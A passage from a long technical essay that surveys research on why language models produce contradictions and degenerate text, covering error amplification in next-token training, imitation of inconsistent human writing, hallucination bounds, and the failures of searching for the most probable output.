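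A subtler kind of noise would persist through a longer prompt. If the bad component matches the good one everywhere except at decisive tokens, where it picks one of two options at random, each decisive token in the prompt favors the good component by only a factor of two. Overcoming odds of 99 to 1 against the good component then takes seven decisive tokens. At one per 1,000 tokens, that requires a prompt of about 7,000 tokens, which is longer than most conversations. But the noise persists this long only because decisive tokens are rare, so this example adds little to the earlier calculation. The bound also measures only how much such a flaw would raise the loss. It gives no reason to expect training to produce the flaw, since removing it would still lower the loss.

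### Errors that grow with length

During training, the model continues text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it continues its own output. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) defines separate losses for these two situations because mistakes in early steps become part of the input to later ones. In *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training*, Arora (2024) calls likelihood training myopic because it treats writing a text as a series of separate classification problems.

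Arora also measured the effect in open-ended generation. The extra error from models continuing their own output grew almost linearly with length and exceeded 70 percent with greedy search. Log-perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token after human text, as expected, since both measure prediction in that setting. Its correlation with the extra error per token from generation was only 0.40.

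Some early mistakes do no lasting damage. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats errors as additive, but counts a text as having drifted only once it has committed to a meaning and can no longer reach the intended one. For example, a story drifts if the model kills off the wrong character, but not if it writes "basically" instead of "essentially". Once the wrong character is dead, the model can stay consistent with its mistake or return to the original plot and contradict itself.

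Compounding can't account for Li and colleagues' scoring results, because they supplied the contexts and the replies themselves. It could make contradictions more frequent in long generated texts. Whether it has to depends on the model class, which is the set of all models that training could produce. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this question with a guarantee of the form

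D²(learned, true) ≤ C × D²(best in class, true) + (a term that shrinks with more data)

D is the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions and, unlike the KL divergence, can't become infinite. It also limits the loss of quality, because for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of texts without a contradiction, the learned model's average is at most D below the true distribution's. C, the approximation factor, compares the model that training selects with the best one available.

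If the class contains the true distribution, the first term on the right is zero. Rohatgi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the error from next-token log loss then doesn't grow with length, as long as longer texts don't require a richer class. If the class does not contain the true distribution, they prove that C can grow in proportion to the length H.

Their proof uses a class of only two models, which is easier to follow with numbers. Let every reply be 100 tokens long, and let people answer most prompts with a string of a's and rare prompts with a string of b's:

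| Prompt | Share of prompts | Human reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 76.9% | all a | correct | correct |
| Uncommon | 23.0% | all a | correct | first token wrong 1 time in 5 |
| Rare | 0.1% | all b | gives each b a probability of 0.1 | correct |

Model A gets 0.1 percent of replies wrong and model B gets 4.6 percent wrong. Model A's loss on each rare reply it gets wrong is 100 × ln 10, or 230 nats, which gives it an average loss of 0.23 nats over all prompts. Model B's average loss is 0.05 nats, so likelihood training selects model B regardless of the amount of data. If replies were twice as long, model A's loss on each failure would double, and training would select model B even if model B made twice as many errors.

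Rohatgi and colleagues call this error amplification. The damage comes from the large penalty for missing text, which grows with length and pushes training towards the worse model. Despite the name, model B's mistakes do not compound. It gets one token wrong and then continues normally.

Some model classes can't match human text, however much data they are trained on. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that states a large number and then its prime factors. An author can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which is thought to be intractable when the primes are large enough.

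Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, for any method that adds up separate losses for each token, the factor C grows at least in proportion to length in the worst case. Their proof assumes that each position in the text has its own parameters, whereas real language models share parameters across positions. In the example behind the proof, the best available model's error also shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, so even a large C multiplies a tiny number. A method that compares models on whole texts, using a bounded function in place of the logarithm, keeps C constant. Given enough data, it would choose model A in the two-model example, because a single disastrous text could no longer dominate the total.

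This better method is impractical because it has to test each candidate model against every other. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better than next-token training, provided that a problem called learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers assume. When there are only two kinds of token, learning in blocks of K tokens can still reduce the factor to about H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K. These are worst-case results, so they show that minimizing next-token loss can produce a bad model, but not how often it does so for ordinary text.

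### The reply from the optimum

The main reply to this view is that a model with the lowest possible loss would give contradictions only the probability they have in human text. The objection must then be about either finite models and finite data or the decision to imitate human text at all.

Cao and Vempala prove a version of the reply for models of limited size. They consider any small program that reads a text so far plus the next k tokens and returns 1 or 0, such as one that returns 1 when the new tokens contradict the earlier text. If the program returns 1 more often on the model's continuations than on people's, it can be used to build a better language model. The new model multiplies the old model's probability for each k-token continuation by exp(−α) wherever the program returns 1, where α is the difference between the two rates, and rescales the results to sum to one. With the blocks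 of k tokens suitably placed, this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token.

So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by about that much, no program of the given size can tell the model's continuations from human ones with an advantage of α. Nobody has to write the program or label contradictions, because the proof requires only that such a program could exist. This answers the objection about positive examples, at least in principle.

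The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If a model contradicts the earlier text in 10 percentage points more of its 50-token continuations than people do, correcting this is guaranteed to lower the loss by only 0.00005 nats per token, which would take a perplexity of 20 to 19.999. The loss does penalize contradictions that people don't make, but the penalty can be very small. The theorem also concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current models, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size. The network can stay fairly small, but the proof allows its computing steps per token to grow faster than exponentially with k. The theorem explains why next-token training can produce consistent text, but it doesn't show that any particular model has been trained far enough.

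Stiennon and colleagues' experiment supports the other form of the complaint, that human text is the wrong target. They trained models by likelihood to reproduce the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. They then asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict these preferences, and used reinforcement learning to train models whose summaries it scored highly. In 61 percent of comparisons, raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the users' own. For a likelihood-trained model ten times larger, the figure was 43 percent.

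In a separate rating of overall quality, 20 percent of summaries from a likelihood-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters received the top score, compared with 23 percent of the users' summaries and 45 percent of those from a feedback-trained model of the same size. On this measure, the likelihood-trained model did nearly as well as the writing it imitated but still fell well short of what people want. The experiment did not measure contradictions, and the feedback-trained models had information that the likelihood-trained ones never had. Still, the result matters for consistency to the extent that people contradict themselves in the writing that models imitate.

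## The view that a faithful model of human text must allow errors

On the second view, models give contradictions high probability because they have learned that people contradict themselves and each other in writing. Likelihood training is meant to match the distribution of human text, so on this view it is working correctly, and the mistake is to expect more from imitation. Some researchers make the stronger claim that even a model trained on error-free text would have to produce some errors.

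### Contradictions that people write

Even carefully edited text contains contradictions. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and had an AI system search the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that conflicted with them. The system flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample. The true rate may be higher, because the system can miss conflicts. In a separate set of 331 confirmed contradictions, 55 percent were numerical, and 42 percent of the numerical ones were off by one, often in a date.

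In one example, Wikipedia dates the duchy of Châtellerault to 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates it to 1492. If half of all documents gave the first date, half gave the second, and none gave both, a perfect model of those documents would also give only one date in each text it wrote. Two separately sampled texts would disagree half the time, but neither would contradict itself. Disagreement between authors can therefore explain why a model gives different answers on different occasions, but not why it contradicts itself within one conversation.

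Contradictions within a text have other sources. Someone who has just written "I do not like running" may add "I love running" as sarcasm, or quote a sister who says it. In a novel, the second sentence may be a character's lie, and in a discussion thread it may be the next person's comment. People also correct themselves, as when they mention two brothers and then remember a third. Readers usually understand how such sentences fit together, but an annotator who saw only the two sentences would label them a contradiction.

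A faithful model has to give these continuations their share of probability. When the context doesn't show which situation applies, the model has to average over the possibilities:

q(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × q(y | x, s)

Suppose that 95 percent of the time the next sentence is a sincere remark by the same speaker, who writes "I love running" once in 10,000 cases. In the other 5 percent it is sarcasm, a quotation or another speaker's remark, and "I love running" appears once in 50 cases. Its overall probability is then about 0.0011, eleven times as high as in the sincere case. More than 90 percent of that probability comes from the unusual situations. Clear signs of a single sincere speaker should remove most of it, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' model doing better on full dialogues.

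Counting claims without their context hides where they occur. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) describe Knext, a program that collects general claims from text. It extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. They suggest that such mistaken claims come from inaccurate or fantastical texts, or from the program mishandling a negation. A language model also processes the surrounding words, so it can in principle learn where such claims occur and what usually follows them.

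### What people leave unsaid

Gordon and Van Durme mainly discuss reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Mentions of plane crashes were more than twice as common as mentions of motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

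They trace the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow. What they leave out also depends on what they have already said. Readers assume that a Canadian citizen comes from Canada, so writers rarely say so, but if the person comes from Egypt, they do say so. A faithful model should therefore often give a surprising sentence more probability than one readers could have inferred. This may partly explain why restatements of the premise did badly in Li and colleagues' one-sentence test.

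Early tests suggested that language models exaggerate reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared published statistics on how often people do various things, from blinking to dying, with the scores that three models gave the corresponding verbs. All three models were further from the real frequencies (KL divergence of 3.08 to 3.77) than simple phrase counts were (2.94). But the scores came from short prompts such as "The person is", and a model that continues them with "dying" is predicting what people write after those words, not estimating how people spend their time.

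Larger models did better when prompted for what is typical. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the usual colors of objects. "Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana" in Google Books, so phrase counts give the wrong answer. The right answers came from human judgments of 521 objects, collected for *The World of an Octopus* (2021) because answers taken from text would have the same bias. For objects with one typical color, phrase counts were right 44 percent of the time and GPT-2 40 percent. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82 percent when the prompt included five examples, and Google's PaLM reached 81 percent.

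The large models may still have been following human text when they did this. After "It is known that most bananas have the color", people would write "yellow", however often they mention green bananas elsewhere. A better model of text learns what follows that particular phrase. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may have learned how people use words like "most".

Colors may also be an easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, points out that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can combine what it knows about each. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", and captions that teach these time relations make up only about 0.2 percent of the data.

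Reporting bias is a weaker explanation for contradictions than for misjudgments of what is typical. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) observes that the bias makes likely and unlikely events hard to tell apart, but that impossible events almost never appear in text, and models correctly give them low probability. People report surprising things more often than ordinary ones, but they have no similar reason to sincerely deny what they have just said.

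### Why clean text is not enough

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, proves that a model may have to produce errors even if every training text is correct. The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels texts as valid or invalid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Then make up a test in which half of the items are valid texts, which appear as often as people write them, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise calls it an error. If the classifier mislabels a fraction m of the test items, then

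error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. The quantity δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the human distribution gives to the same texts.

The proof covers errors above the threshold and valid texts below it, since these are the items the classifier mislabels. The factor of two arises because each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|.

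Suppose that 30 percent of the valid text people write falls below the threshold. The classifier mislabels all of that 30 percent, which adds 0.15 to m and so 0.30 to the bound. The model's own output must also fall below the threshold about 30 percent of the time, give or take δ. Nearly all of this low-probability output must be errors, because at most |V| valid texts fall below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

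The bound is useful only if δ is small, and likelihood training tends to make it small. Suppose 70 percent of human text lay above the threshold and the model put only 60 percent of its probability there. Multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same constant, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss. δ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that constant, and once training has brought the model to a minimum, this change can no longer lower the loss.

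Birthdays show how large m can be. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and at most two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The version of the theorem that includes prompts replaces |V|/|E| with the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which gives 2/364, or about 0.0055.

Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share is also an estimate of how often a new statement will give a birthday that the data doesn't contain at all. The reasoning is that a collection with many one-off items is probably still far from complete. For a person whose birthday is missing, the model has no information about which date is right, so on average the classifier mislabels half of the test items about that person. That gives an m of at least 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1,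 and therefore

error rate ≥ 0.2 − 0.0055 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The extra term allows for chance variation in a training set of N examples. With 100 million examples it is 0.015, so a model with a δ of zero must answer wrongly at least 18 percent of the time. A simple model in the paper comes close to this limit. It memorizes every birthday in the data and picks a random date for everyone else, so it is wrong about 20 percent of the time.

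A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but likelihood training favors guessing because people who write down a birthday usually know it. If the training texts always give a date, a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, on each new birthday. A model that says "I don't know" 99 percent of the time and guesses evenly otherwise has a loss of 10.5 nats.

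A model can avoid the bound only by having a large δ. For example, a model that only repeats its training texts makes no errors, but 20 percent of what people write is new, so its δ is about 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. Its loss on any new statement is infinite, because it gives such statements zero probability.

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of the bound without prompts. Working in the same framework, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model cannot avoid errors just by giving up calibration, meaning the agreement with human frequencies that δ measures. A model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to false ones, and more data does not solve the problem as long as the model produces new statements.

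Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on small models that predicted each word from only the previous one and were trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from zero to 100 percent, the share of false statements in the output rose from about zero to about 50 percent. Calibration also got worse, which is why the share of false statements could stay below 100 percent.

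They also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40 percent without reducing accuracy, although the improvement was statistically significant in only six of the eight setups. The result supports the theory's main practical claim, that a model can become more reliable by matching the data less closely.

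### Errors that the context reveals

The birthday argument assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, as Das and Srivastava point out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the underlying distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from observation, and systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules. The conflict between "I don't have pets" and "I have a cat" is a systematic fact. Anyone who knows what the words mean can see it, even if the two sentences have never appeared together.

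Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a source text it has been given, as in translation or summarization. If a program can detect such errors by comparing the output with the source, it can also filter them out. The same reasoning applies to output that contradicts a chatbot's persona or the earlier turns of a conversation.

The inequality still holds for visible contradictions, but a large m then means that the model is weak, not that the information is missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model that sees only the previous two words and must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so if the prompts are equally common, the model is wrong half the time whatever it answers. The earlier model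 that couldn't carry over its first answer about having a pet had the same problem. A model that can see the first word could get every case right. In another of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "two" or "three" in each of ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. The training data was probably similar, so the paper attributes the difference to the model.

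A model can still contradict itself about arbitrary facts across conversations. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Two dates guessed independently and uniformly from the 365 days of the year would differ 364 times in 365. Within one conversation, though, the first guess becomes part of the context, and people who mention their birthday twice nearly always give the same date. A faithful model would therefore repeat its guess, even though the guess is wrong.

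### Training on right and wrong answers

If the training texts contain mistakes that a careful reader could catch, a faithful model has to reproduce those too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

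Pair accuracy, which measures how often a model scores the right solution above the wrong one, can reach 100 percent even if the model has no preference for the truth. A model that only reproduced the proportions in its training data would give the right solution half of the probability. A random error can take many forms, on average 12 per problem in this experiment, and a model that hasn't memorized which error it saw may spread the other half evenly over all of them, giving each about 4 percent. The right solution is then 12 times as probable as any single error, so it scores higher in every pair. Krestnikov calls this mass splitting.

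To correct for it, Krestnikov listed every error that the generating program could have produced and added up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(errorᵢ)]

A model that matches the training proportions scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, however many forms the errors take. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule |
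|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the right solution 59.0 percent of the probability against random errors, which is more than its share of the data. That is 9 percentage points above chance, about a quarter of the 37-point advantage measured by pair accuracy. Against a consistent false rule, the right solution got 48.8 percent, so the model showed no preference for the truth. This share was slightly below half mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and it was 49.3 percent on problems where both solutions had the same length.

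The low shares for the smaller models are harder to interpret, because small models also assign probability to errors absent from their training data, which could hide a preference for right solutions. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without any wrong solutions, the largest assigned 99.7 percent of the probability to the right answer, but the smallest assigned it only 64.1 percent. In further experiments with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the right solution's share was again a little above half against random errors (56.6 percent for the largest model) and about half against errors that followed a consistent rule.

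An earlier version of the paper explained the preference by compression. A single correct rule is a shorter description of the data than a long list of unrelated errors, so a model under pressure to compress its data should favor the rule. The main evidence was an experiment that varied the number of false rules. When the wrong solutions followed one of two rules at random instead of always the same one, pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent. But the right solution's share of the total stayed at 48 percent, so the increase was due to mass splitting. A second experiment, which used false rules with increasingly long descriptions, also failed to show the predicted rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

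Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In models with 474 million parameters, the right solution's share was 54.9 percent when the errors were random and 43.4 percent when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Krestnikov cautions that the second group of models may simply have made less confident predictions about the arithmetic. Even in those models, the right solution was more probable than the particular error in the training data. And in another experiment, the truth did have a larger share than one false rule, at 55.6 percent, for reasons that Krestnikov could not identify.

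These results support the imitation view by showing that visible contradictions can come from imitation alone. A reader can catch the mistake in 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 from the line itself, and models trained on clean problems of a similar kind almost never favor such errors. With enough mistakes in the training text, a model of the same size gives them about 40 percent of the probability or more. But half of the solutions in this experiment were wrong, far above the error rate of ordinary writing. The 3.3 percent that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia includes conflicts between different articles, so a faithful model of Wikipedia should contradict itself within a single text less often than that.

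Mass splitting may also favor the contradictions in the dialogue experiments. Suppose a model assigns 90 percent of its probability to consistent replies, split evenly among 50 wordings, and 10 percent to contradictory replies, split evenly between two. Each consistent wording then has a probability of 1.8 percent and each contradictory one 5 percent. A contradictory wording would score higher than a consistent one in every pairwise comparison, although nine out of ten sampled replies would be consistent.

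Li and colleagues compared "I love running" with "I despise running", but someone who dislikes running is more likely to say that they hate it, can't stand it or would rather swim. The low probability of "despise" may partly reflect the many other ways to express the same dislike. Krestnikov could add up all the forms of an error because a program had generated them, but nobody can list every way to say that one dislikes running.

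## The view that searching for the most probable text is at fault

On the third view, likelihood training gives models usable probabilities, and the bad text comes from searching for the most probable output. This search returns the single wording with the highest probability, however small that probability is, which makes mass splitting a particular problem. Researchers developed the case for this view in 2019 and 2020, mostly in work on translation and story-like text.

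### Loops and empty translations

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 the openings of web documents and had it continue them for up to 200 tokens. One opening reports that scientists have found English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. Beam search began a sentence about a published study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. The table gives the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 itself and the share that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times:

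| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, beam size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, here 95 percent. This excludes the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together make plain sampling incoherent.

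A more thorough search would not have found better text, because the human continuations were much less probable than the loops. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable, so the probability of each token in a loop soon approaches one. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing never stays highly probable for long because people avoid stating the obvious, as Grice's principle predicts.

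Beam search only approximates the mode, the most probable text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Because every extra token lowers a text's probability, the search can abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far.

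The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, while beam search with a beam size of 10 scored 30.3 and never returned an empty text. Beam search did better because it failed to find the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences.

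Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they think fails to check that a translation covers the content of the original. Their result with a larger model supports this to some extent, since its most probable translation was empty for only 25.8 percent of sentences. But another of their results suggests that the probabilities were good apart from a bias towards short translations. On about half of the test set, exact search restricted to translations as long as the human one scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

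### A mode that almost never occurs

The most probable outcome can be very unlike a typical one even when the probabilities are correct. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with repeated draws that give A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. For 100 draws, the most probable sequence is all As, but its probability is only about 2 in 10 billion. Any particular sequence with 20 Bs is about a trillion times less probable than that, but there are so many such sequences that nearly every set of 100 draws contains around 20 Bs.

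Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the same holds for translation. (MAP decoding means searching for the mode.) They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the different translations. On sentences similar to the training data, the samples covered between 16 and 58 percent of the total probability on average, depending on the languages. On less familiar text in Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, they covered less than 1 percent. When the 1,000 samples for a sentence included any empty translations, they included about 1.2 on average.

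Eikema and Aziz conclude that a mode with so little probability is close to arbitrary, and that its faults are weak evidence about the model or its training. The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, word choice and word order, while beam search output differed from them in all three. Sampling instead of searching also corrected the word counts of Li and colleagues' chatbot.

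Single samples still made worse translations than beam search did. Eikema and Aziz therefore tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples, here 30, and returns the one most similar on average to the others. An empty translation can't win, because it resembles none of the rest. Averaged over six translation directions, the scores on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, were:

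| Method | Text like the training data | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 25.9 | 22.4 |
| Beam search | 29.4 | 28.6 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 30.2 | 28.8 |

In principle, this method also avoids mass splitting. If nine in ten sampled replies say in various ways that the speaker dislikes running, it should return one of those, even if "I love running" is the most probable single sentence. But this requires a similarity measure that is sensitive to negation, and measures based on shared words give a sentence and its denial high similarity scores.

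### Human ratings rise and then fall

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of generated text changes with its probability. They selected 100 GPT-2 continuations, from very improbable to very probable, and asked crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale. For texts of 30 tokens, ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 nats (a perplexity of about 6.9) and then fell. They call this fall the likelihood trap.

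One of their prompts is a complaint about a company's phone menu. The continuation at −229 nats is a string of garbled names, the one at −86 nats is a sensible accusation that the company is making excuses, and the one at −23 nats repeats the prompt. The turning point is approximate, because each point on the curve averages five texts.

Less than 0.5 percent of texts sampled from GPT-2 lie beyond the turning point, so higher probability went with higher quality for nearly everything the model would write. Probability is therefore still worth considering when choosing text, although the trap is a reason not to maximize it.

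In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) compared plain sampling, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted, with fifteen settings of three decoding methods. Plain sampling got the lowest ratings. They attribute this to the KL divergence, which penalizes a model only lightly for giving probability to bad text, so on their account the probabilities themselves are partly at fault.

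### How a little noise produces a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can have a terrible mode. Suppose that a prompt has N good answers, all equally common. In a fraction ε of the training examples, one of M bad outputs, also equally common, replaces the good answer. A perfect model then gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output a probability of ε/M. A bad output becomes the mode when

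ε/M > (1 − ε)/N

Multiplying both sides by MN gives εN > M − εM, and collecting the terms in ε gives

ε > M/(M + N)

With 20 good translations of a short sentence and 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 10/30, so more than a third of the data would have to be noise for a bad output to be the most probable. An abstract for a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, which lowers the threshold to 10/(10 + 2¹⁰⁰), or about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is noise, each bad output has a probability of 10⁻¹³, more than 10¹⁷ times that of any good abstract. Sampling from the model would still produce a bad output only about once in a trillion tries.

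Assuming that good answers are equally common gives the lowest possible threshold for the noise rate. If one good abstract had a probability of one in a million, the noise rate would have to exceed about one in 100,000. The general point still holds, because even the most probable wording becomes less probable as answers get longer and more open-ended. Yoshida and colleagues call the bad outputs low-entropy distractors, because noise has this effect only when it takes few forms.

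They then ran exact searches on five models. LLaMA-7B is a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other developers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese to English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | final sentence of a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | following instructions | 70.7% |
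| Alpaca | following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | following instructions | 7.7% |

As the argument predicts, most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer. The model gave an empty reply an average probability of about 0.00011. If a good answer involves 14 choices between two equally likely wordings, every complete answer is less probable than that. The translation results also fit the argument, since the probability of an empty translation fell for longer inputs, but the mode was empty more often because the probability of each good translation fell faster.

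When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of the output, the modes of the translation and story models were nearly always fluent and relevant. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the mode without a fixed length was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. The search was too slow for outputs of more than 12 tokens, so these results don't show what the modes of longer texts look like.

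Fixing the length also would not be enough for LLaMA-7B, because its mode sometimes just repeated the prompt. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), gives the example of a prompt about getting a new puppy.

The argument shows that a good model can have a bad mode, but not that the models in the table were good. Yoshida and colleagues themselves attribute the story model's empty modes to model error. The model gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, although empty endings were much rarer than that in its training stories.

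They also describe noise that has the opposite effect. If each word in a collection of good 100-word stories is misspelled with a probability of 1 in 10, a perfect model of these stories makes ten spelling mistakes per sample on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. The most probable text has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable one. Sampling therefore goes wrong when errors are individually improbable but have many chances to occur, while the search for the most probable text goes wrong when the errors take few forms.

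### Loops and sharpening in newer models

Exact search requires too much compute for the largest models, so evidence about newer models is less direct. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that providers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 to prevent loops.

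In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 tokens or words at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 percent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 percent. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30 percent, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in only 4 percent.

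Decoding alone can't easily explain why the student loops more often than the teacher, because a student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often under the same decoding method. Pipis and colleagues propose that the student fails to learn the difficult steps. Suppose at some point the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. A student that can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones gets the lowest loss by giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is then the most probable action, so greedy search chooses it again and again.

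Raising the temperature lets the student model escape repetitive loops, but Pipis and colleagues found that its responses were still much longer than the teacher's. They call temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. This evidence suggests that searching for probable text exposes errors in the model's probabilities and also creates problems of its own.

Favoring probable text has helped in other experiments. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each complete text to a power α greater than 1 and rescaled the results. With α at 4, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but it ignores how probable the continuation after each token will be. Karan and Du sampled approximately from the sharpened distribution and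 got a base model, with no further training, to reason about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power sampling algorithms do not reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly kept only the most probable partial texts, gave most of the benefit. When they fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution more closely, the gains were inconsistent across models and tasks.

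These results fit the rising part of Zhang and colleagues' curve. Choosing the most probable of a few dozen samples favors good solutions without reaching the extremely probable texts that an exact search would find. Math problems also have one right answer, so a short, bad output is less likely to be more probable than every good one.

### Probability and quality after preference training

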